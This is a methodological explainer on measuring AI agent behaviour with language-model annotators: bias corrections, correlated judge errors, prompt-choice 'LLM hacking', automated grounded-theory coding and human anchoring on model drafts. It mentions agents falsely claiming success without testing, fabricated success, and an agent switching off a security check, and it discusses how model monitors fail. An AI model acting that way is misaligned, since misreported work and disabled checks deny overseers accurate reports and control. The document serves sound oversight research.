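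Suppose the model flags 24% of the 5,000 transcripts, and people label a random 200. They find the behaviour in 12 transcripts that the model had not flagged, and reject 4 that it had. The model therefore undercounted by (12 − 4) / 200, or 4 percentage points, in this subset. Adding that to 24% gives an estimate of 28%. If people found the behaviour in 26% of the subset, the estimate is two points above their rate because the model flagged only 22% of the subset, compared with 24% of all the transcripts, so the subset probably contained slightly too few cases.

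The standard error is approximately

SE = √[ (variance of the differences) / n + (variance of the model's labels) / N ]

where n is the size of the subset and N is the total. Here it is √(0.0784/200 + 0.1824/5,000) = 0.021, which gives a 95% interval from 24% to 32%. The 200 human labels alone would give 20% to 32%. To get an interval as narrow as the corrected one without the model, people would have to read about 450 transcripts.

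The gain depends on how often the model is wrong compared with how common the behaviour is. For the 2% code, the model makes more errors than there are real cases, and the corrected interval would be about 60% wider than the one from human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the model's labels a weight between 0 and 1. With the best weight here, about 0.24, the interval would be about 10% narrower than with human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction for yes-or-no labels, as reported in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

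The subset has to be random, and the team must not have used it to tune the prompt. Suppose the team instead gathers a subset in which half the transcripts contain the behaviour found in 2% of all transcripts. The model would flag 42.5% of the subset, so the average difference would be +0.075 and the estimate 6.5% + 7.5% = 14%. Rogan and Gladen's correction would still give 2% if the model's sensitivity and specificity were the same in the subset as elsewhere. Lee and colleagues prefer this correction for that reason, since teams often collect human labels once and reuse them on later data.

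### When some transcripts are more likely to get a human label

The test sample in the previous section was deliberately uneven: people labelled 100 of the 1,200 flagged transcripts and 100 of the 3,800 unflagged ones. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method for such samples, called design-based supervised learning. Each transcript gets a corrected label:

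corrected label = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the predicted label, Y is the human label, and π is the probability that the team selects this transcript for human labelling. R is 1 if a person labelled the transcript and 0 otherwise.

In the simplest case, g is the language model's own label. A transcript that no person read keeps that label. A flagged transcript had a 1 in 12 chance of selection, so if a person rejects the flag, its corrected label is 1 + 12 × (0 − 1) = −11. An unflagged transcript had a 1 in 38 chance, so a missed case has a corrected label of 38. These values are meaningless for single transcripts, but their total is right on average. The model flagged 1,200 transcripts, and people rejected 10 flags and found 8 missed cases, so the total is 1,200 − 120 + 304 = 1,384, or 27.7%. This matches the estimate from scaling up the two groups.

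In the full method, a second statistical model learns to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information, such as the length of the transcript. The team can then use the corrected labels in a regression, for example to test whether unsupported claims are more common on long tasks. The method works even if the predictions are badly biased, but the team must know π, the probability of being chosen for human coding, for every transcript, and it can never be zero. The human-coded sample therefore can't consist of transcripts that someone picked because they looked interesting.

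Egami and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning on datasets that already had human labels. In one on misinformation, the language model was 77.6% accurate and its raw rates were off by 9.0 points. The usual 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 1% of the time. With 100 human labels, the method removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true rate 96.2% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone. On a dataset about toxic language, where the model was 56.6% accurate, the method's typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone.

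### A false difference between two agents

Comparisons between agents are easier to distort than single rates, because the annotating model may make different errors on each agent. Suppose agents X and Y each claim success without testing in 20% of their transcripts. On X, the annotator has the same sensitivity (0.80) and specificity (0.95) as before, and reports 20%. Y claims success more explicitly, which raises the sensitivity to 0.90. But Y also runs its tests through scripts it wrote itself, which the annotator often fails to recognise, so the specificity falls to 0.85. For Y, the annotator reports 0.18 + 0.12 = 30%.

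With 2,500 transcripts from each agent, the 95% interval for this false difference runs from 7.6 to 12.4 points, and coding more transcripts would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

Correcting both rates with error rates measured on X alone widens the false gap from 10 points to 13, because Y's corrected rate becomes (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 33%. Fiedler calls this correction shared calibration and shows that dividing by J, here 0.75, magnifies any mismatch between the two systems.

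Fiedler demonstrated the problem on biology questions with known answers. The language model Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B. A third model, Mistral Large, then judged the answers.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judgements | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan and Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
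| Rogan and Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw judgements and the shared correction both put the wrong model ahead, with intervals that exclude zero. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. When J is this low, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, so an unlucky labelled sample may explain the overstatement.

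Checking whether J differs between the systems would have caught the problem in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the difference in J could have been chance, and the two models were only 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero, while PPI++ put it behind by 0.9 points, with an interval that included zero. A team comparing agents should therefore label a random subset from each agent and publish the annotator's sensitivity and specificity on each subset.

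### Estimating the annotator's bias with the result

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, put the annotator and the evaluated system into one regression. A simple version for agents X and Y is

log-odds of yes = β₀ + β₁ × annotator + β₂ × agent + β₃ × annotator × agent

where "annotator" is 0 for a person and 1 for the model, "agent" is 0 for X and 1 for Y, and the log-odds of a probability P are ln[P / (1 − P)]. β₁ measures whether the model says yes more often than people do on X's transcripts. β₂ is the difference between the agents according to people, and β₃ is the extra difference that appears only in the model's labels.

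In the example, people find 20% for both agents, while the model reports 20% and 30%. β₁ and β₂ are then 0 and β₃ is 0.54, so the regression attributes the whole gap to the annotator. Without β₃, it would attribute part of the gap to the agents.

Dubois and colleagues use a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each β. They also extend it to scores from 1 to 10, groups of graders, and preferences between two answers. The Institute's summary, *LLM judges on trial*, adds counts to this list, such as the number of mistakes in a response.

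The framework can also explain a low agreement score. In one example, Krippendorff's α between people and models was below zero. The regression showed that the models were consistently stricter than the people but ranked the answers similarly. After the researchers removed each grader's average strictness from the simulated scores, α was much higher. A team that saw only the first α might have discarded graders whose main fault was a consistent difference in strictness, which the team could have corrected.

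All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show how the method works, not how biased real annotators are. The method also needs enough human labels for every agent. With 100 labels per agent, the 20% rates from the human labels would leave the difference between X and Y uncertain by about 11 points either way, which is too much to rule out a real gap of 10 points.

### When a different prompt changes the conclusion

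Teams also have to choose a model and a prompt, and two reasonable choices can lead to opposite findings. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in social science in *Large Language Model Hacking*. The term comes from p-hacking, where researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result, but it also covers honest researchers who happen to choose a model and prompt that give a wrong conclusion.

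The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets and had 18 language models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task. This produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as right-wing economic positions in Conservative and Labour manifestos. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the conclusion from human labels.

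| Error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Finds a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk of a wrong conclusion gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a difference and those where they don't. Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. For example, a p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with the model's counts as a wrong conclusion. The risk was highest near the 0.05 threshold, at around 70%, but remained substantial far from it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer labelling errors. However, higher accuracy did not always help. On one task, a model with an F₁ score of 0.93 still led to wrong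 conclusions half the time.

Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. For 68.3% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Each task had at least 90 combinations, from 18 models and at least five prompts, so a few false positives are unsurprising. But even the seven best models alone could produce a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses. A team can guard against this by fixing its model and prompt before it sees any results, and by publishing the results from every combination it tried.

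Baumann and colleagues found no relationship between the risk and how well human annotators agreed, but this is limited evidence because they had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, and α was then exactly 1 for most tasks where they could calculate it. They also found that a model could pass the alternative annotator test from the previous section and still lead to wrong conclusions. That test doesn't check whether the model's errors are spread evenly across the groups being compared.

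They were less positive than Egami and colleagues about statistical corrections. Combining human and model labels without a correction produced false differences for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Design-based supervised learning and a related method greatly reduced this, but missed real differences far more often, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used a language model. The two studies are compatible because a correction removes bias, but the precision of the corrected estimate comes largely from the human labels, and 100 of them are too few to reveal a small difference, with or without model labels.

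### Why a second model is a weak check

Having another language model code the same transcripts costs much less than human labelling. High agreement between the two models would be good evidence that their labels are right if their errors were unrelated, but errors in common raise agreement while making the shared labels less accurate. Two models that each label 90% of transcripts correctly and make unrelated errors agree on 82%, like the two people in the previous section, and 99% of those shared labels are right. If half of each model's errors are also the other's, they agree on 90%, but only 94% of the shared labels are right. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every transcript, and 10% of the shared labels are wrong.

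Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show that models share errors. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for the company.

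Two models can easily share more errors than random picking would produce, since many questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. Some answer keys may also be wrong, in which case two good models that both answered correctly would be counted as sharing an error. This could explain part of the increase among accurate models, but not why models from the same company are more alike.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' answers are, beyond what their accuracy would predict. They had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of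 those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B).

Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key inflates the scores of weaker models, especially related ones, because mistakes that match that model's own are marked as correct. Using an annotator model from a different company than the agents reduces this risk, but Goel and colleagues found that the bias extends to similar models from other families.

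These studies used questions with known answers, and nobody has shown that errors overlap as much when models code transcripts. But the κ of 0.808 between two companies' models in *Between the Commits* doesn't rule out that much overlap. A second model is more useful for choosing which transcripts people should read. When the two models disagree on a transcript, at least one of them is wrong, so people can start with those transcripts. They also need to read a random sample of the transcripts on which the models agree, because that is where any shared errors will be.

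## Can a language model build the codebook or draft the labels?

In the running example, people wrote the codebook and the gold labels, and the model only applied the codes. A model can also read the first transcripts and propose codes, or draft labels for people to check. Both save a lot of reading. But if people start from the model's suggestions, their agreement with it and with each other is weaker evidence that the codes are right.

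### How AutoTraceGT works

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoTraceGT, a series of language-model agents that carry out grounded theory on transcripts in rounds of 30 drawn at random.

1. The open coder reads each transcript in chunks of 50 messages and passes a short memo from one chunk to the next. For each episode, it writes a code of two to five words, notes the steps covered and copies a quotation. Its prompt asks for the kind of behaviour, so "persists without adjusting strategy" is a good code and "retries failed action" is not.
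2. The axial coder groups the round's codes into categories, defines them and describes how they relate.
3. The manager compares these categories with the existing codebook. It can add a category, merge it into an existing one, split one or flag a problem, and it logs a reason each time. Its instructions are to merge whenever a compatible category exists.
4. The process stops when additions make up less than 20% of the manager's actions in two consecutive rounds.
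5. A last agent writes an account of why some attempts fail.

The log lets a person trace how a category grew. In one codebook for a coding agent, "edit application errors" began with 9 supporting codes and had 84 after the manager merged ten later proposals into it. A complete codebook cost between $0.74 and $1.91 with GPT-5-mini.

Showing the axial coder whether each attempt succeeded conflicts with the usual rules for human coders, and may lead it to describe the same behaviour less favourably when the attempt failed.

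### Does merging first guarantee saturation?

A manager instructed to favor merging will add fewer categories as the codebook grows, because there are more categories to merge into. The decline in additions could therefore come from the instruction rather than the transcripts. Lu and colleagues tested this on one set of coding-agent transcripts by telling the manager to treat adding and merging equally. Additions averaged 12.9% of its actions, compared with 12.5% before, and the run still met the stopping rule. The instruction to favor merging is therefore not the only reason additions become rare, but it does affect the size of the codebook, which had 26 categories without that instruction and 20 with it.

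The stopping rule is also lenient. If the axial coder proposes 12 categories and the manager adds two of them, the rate is 17% and the round counts towards saturation. Most runs on the coding-agent data ended well below the limit, with a median rate of 5.6%. But when Lu and colleagues lowered the limit to 10%, GPT-4.1-mini needed seven more rounds on average, or about 210 more transcripts.

Rare behaviour may not reach the manager. The axial coder is instructed to set aside one-off codes that fit no category as "underdeveloped", and the stopping rule counts only categories. Some codebooks also rest on few transcripts. With GPT-5-mini, the codebook for customer-service agents took three rounds, or about 90 transcripts, too few to find rare behaviour reliably.

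GAIA and WebShop, two of the benchmarks used in the comparison with human codes, could not have reached saturation under the published settings. Each had 50 transcripts, enough for only two rounds of up to 30. Saturation requires two consecutive rounds with few or no additions to the codebook, but the first round starts with an empty codebook, so nearly every code in it is an addition. Either these runs used smaller batches or they stopped because the transcripts ran out.

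### What the repeated runs show

Lu and colleagues ran the pipeline three times for each combination of three datasets and four models, using different transcripts each time. They compared the codebooks by cosine similarity, which measures how close numerical representations of two texts' meanings are and has a maximum of 1. Codebooks from the same dataset and model had an average similarity of 0.923. For codebooks from different combinations, the median was 0.791, and 95% of pairs scored below 0.901.

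This is good evidence that the pipeline isn't producing random lists, but weaker evidence that two runs find the same codes. The measure compares the average position of the categories in each codebook, so replacing one category out of 20 moves that average by only a twentieth of the distance between the old category and the new one. The codebooks with 20 and 26 categories had a similarity of 0.957, higher than the average for two ordinary runs. A team that cares about a particular rare code needs to compare the lists category by category.

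Codebooks from different models also overlapped more than chance would explain on every dataset. But all four models came from OpenAI, and models from one company tend to share errors. In a further test on the coding-agent data, Google's Gemini 3 Flash ended with a median of 11 categories, about half as many as GPT-5-mini found in the run described above. So the number of codes depends on the model as well as the agent's behaviour.

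None of these tests shows that the categories are correct, or that two people could apply them consistently. Lu and colleagues advise treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

### Comparison with human taxonomies

For three benchmarks, an earlier team had sorted agents' failures by hand. Lu and colleagues ran AutoTraceGT on the same transcripts and had GPT-5 judge which of the pipeline's categories matched a human code. Recall should be the share of human codes that match a pipeline category, and precision the share of pipeline categories that match a human code. The paper names both measures but gives no formula, and the reported values don't fit these definitions.

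| Benchmark | Human codes | Pipeline's categories | Reported recall | Reported precision | Categories without a match | Precision this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 15 | 20 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 7 | 65% |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 11 | 17 | 73.7% | 63.2% | 8 | 53% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 10 | 13 | 90.9% | 88.9% | 2 | 85% |

A recall of 75.0% would mean that 11.25 of the 15 human codes had a match. Of the six reported figures, only the 60.0% corresponds to a whole number of categories. The last two columns come from a later check of the unmatched categories, and they are inconsistent with all three reported precisions. The figures may come from several runs or from slightly different lists. Until that is clear, they support only the rough conclusion that the pipeline matched most of the human codes.

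In a simpler method, GPT-5-mini read as many transcripts as fit into one prompt and listed the categories at once. This method had a recall of 55% to 64%, and five of its six figures do fit the counts. Working in rounds therefore seems to help, although AutoTraceGT's lists were also longer, which gave them more chances to match.

A team that wants to count failures will care more about the share of transcripts in which the pipeline's categories covered the human explanation of what went wrong. That share was only 58% on GAIA, compared with 82% and 88% on the other two benchmarks.

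Two graduate students reviewed the 17 categories that had no counterpart in the human taxonomies and considered all of them real behaviours. In one, an agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before. Both students classed 14 of them as failures. This suggests that the human taxonomies had gaps, but along with the transcripts the students read the pipeline's memos, which contain arguments for the categories. Adding a few invented categories would have shown whether the students would reject a bad one.

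Lu and colleagues also used the codebooks to predict from the first half of a transcript whether the attempt would fail. With all four models they used, AutoTraceGT's codebook predicted failure better than one from a simple prompt with example transcripts on coding tasks, but worse on customer-service tasks.

### When a model stops finding codes too soon

*Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (Parkington, Teferra and colleagues, 2025) compared how a researcher and GPT-4o coded 99 interviews with healthcare workers about a stressful virtual-reality simulation they had taken part in. GPT-4o stopped finding new codes after 15 to 20 interviews, or after 10 to 15 when it had access to a guide to thematic analysis. The researcher found the common codes within 20 to 30 interviews but needed all 99 to find more scattered ones, such as what had made the simulation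 seem realistic.

The model seems to have reached saturation early because its codes were broad, although Parkington and colleagues count this as an advantage in efficiency. GPT-4o ended with 22 detailed codes and the researcher with 65. For realism, the researcher had 11 codes and the model had eight, spread over four headings. People marked 428 relevant passages in 20 of the interviews, and both versions of the model missed the same 190 (44%).

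One researcher's list can be incomplete or wrong, and more codes are not always better. GPT-4o had a category for ethical considerations that the researcher's list for these questions lacked. It is also an old model, and current ones would probably miss less.

The abstract can also mislead readers because it gives a κ of 0.84 in a sentence about the model, but that figure measures agreement between two human coders.

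### Scoring open codes without an answer key

Both comparisons treat a human list as the standard. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis*, avoid this by comparing each coder with the whole group. A program first merges codes that mean nearly the same thing, such as "user feedback" and "feedback from user", into one combined list. It then calculates four measures for each coder:

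- **Coverage** is the share of the combined list that the coder found, with more weight on codes that several coders found.
- **Overlap** is similar but leaves the coder's own contribution out of the combined list.
- **Novelty** measures how much the coder found that nobody else did.
- **Divergence** measures how far the coder's distribution of codes differs from the others'.

They tried this on 127 messages from an online community for users of a physics program, with four people and four differently prompted versions of one language model. They also added deliberately bad coders. One had instructions to write far too many codes, and its coverage, overlap and novelty all rose. Another coded an unrelated conversation, and its coverage fell to 35.6% while its divergence rose from 64.9% to 75.7%.

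High coverage can therefore be a sign of too many codes, so a team should report the number of codes beside it. Low coverage is also hard to interpret, since a coder who had read the wrong conversation still reached coverage of more than a third. Codes that only one coder finds also get the least weight, even if they record something as serious as an agent switching off a security check.

The quality of the combined list depends on the coders in the group. When half of them are versions of one model, a code they all propose gets a high weight even if it reflects that model's habits. A behaviour that every coder misses doesn't affect any score. The measures are most useful for finding coders whose lists need closer review.

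### Labels that begin as a model's draft

Labelling long transcripts takes time, even with a finished codebook. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed attempts by command-line coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each transcript and cited evidence. Two people then independently reviewed the whole transcript, checked the evidence and decided on every label. Their agreement ranged from κ = 0.78 to 0.94, and was 0.83 for the cause of the failure. Weighted κ was at least 0.94 for three points in time, including the step with the decisive error.

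These scores are high for such difficult judgements as deciding at which step an attempt became impossible to rescue. Weighted κ gives credit for near misses, which explains part of the result. But both annotators also started from the same proposed step, and Zhao and colleagues report no agreement score for people working without the draft.

A shared draft can raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. Suppose a code applies to half of all transcripts, and two coders and a model each label 85% correctly, with unrelated errors. Working alone, the coders agree on 74.5% of transcripts, a κ of 0.49. If each coder instead accepts the model's draft on a random 70% of transcripts and judges the rest independently, their accuracy stays at 85%, but their agreement rises to 87% and κ to 0.74. Each coder also matches the model on 92% of transcripts instead of 74.5%, so the model would score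 very well against their labels.

The draft may have made the annotators more accurate by pointing them to a command they would have overlooked. Readers cannot separate the two effects using the published κ. Several of the study's findings depend on these labels, including the finding that 26% of the failed attempts involved fabricated success.

### How strongly people follow a draft

Psychologists call the pull of a first suggestion anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured it in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, the workers labeled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, with five people per excerpt. Only some of them saw suggestions from GPT-4.

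| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F₁ score against the majority label | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The higher figure, 38%, came from the version in which GPT-4's labels were already highlighted on the screen. People followed the suggestions even when told they came from an AI. This can change a study's findings, as in the last row, where the least common motive for getting vaccinated became one of the most common.

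The workers who saw suggestions were more confident but no faster. Schroeder and colleagues chose a subjective task and had no independent standard, so the experiment shows that the labels moved towards GPT-4's but doesn't show that they got worse. They also note that crowd workers may be easier to influence than experts.

Model suggestions can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy specialists assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Their average κ with the model was 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its suggestions. They also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions, which explains why teams find drafts attractive.

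An earlier stage of that study is more relevant to building a codebook. Two of the experts received a list of 22 topics from the model and mostly grouped or deleted them, ending with 12. The other two started without a list and ended with 27. The final list of 20, which all four agreed on, included five topics that were entirely absent from the model's list. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts strongly defended even though it came up in few paragraphs. With only two experts in each group, the difference between 12 and 27 topics could partly reflect personal style.

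*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) points the other way. Two annotators checked a model's emotion labels for 40 short texts, then labelled texts without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers kept showing the model's labels. But 40 texts are too few to rule out a considerable effect on agreement, and the annotators had no written definitions, which makes the comparison a poor guide for a team with a codebook.

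A team can measure the effect on its own transcripts by hiding the draft labels for a random sample. If two coders reach a κ of 0.85 with the draft labels and 0.60 without them, the 0.60 is the measure of how well the codebook works.

### People first, then the model

A model's suggestions do much less damage if people see them only after recording their own labels. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset of texts that reveal something about the speaker, annotators made their first judgements alone and then saw the model's. The comparison showed that, in the original large batches, people were nearly always right when they assigned a label, but for many labels they had found only about half the cases. One annotator had missed that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker. The estimate of half is probably too low for the data as a whole, because the researchers calculated it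 on texts where people and the model had disagreed.

*DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, used the same order. Annotators first labelled independently. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and reconsidered, and often found its label acceptable. The paper rightly warns against treating this second step as an independent measure of agreement.

Shreya Shankar's Error Discovery tool applies a similar division of work to the codebook. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes how a person reads transcripts and writes notes while an AI agent keeps the list of failures up to date. When the person describes a new failure, the agent checks the earlier transcripts for it, which saves the person the recoding that a new code normally requires. The agent also uses the labels so far to choose what the person should read next. The tool's instructions (ai-evals-course,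 *error-discovery*) restrict it to interactive sessions, so the agent cannot finish the analysis alone.

The person can still become anchored, since the agent's list grows while they read. Husain and Shankar's advice to annotate 30 transcripts before looking at any suggestions helps prevent this. Accepting or rejecting the agent's suggestions is also a form of reviewing a draft. Suppose the person has just written the code "switches off a security check" and the agent finds 40 more likely cases. The team could mix these with 40 random transcripts and hide which are which, so that the person has to read each one to decide.

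The same order would suit AutoTraceGT. If the team in the running example runs AutoTraceGT after finishing its own codebook, the team can look up the quotations behind each category missing from the codebook and decide whether to add a code.
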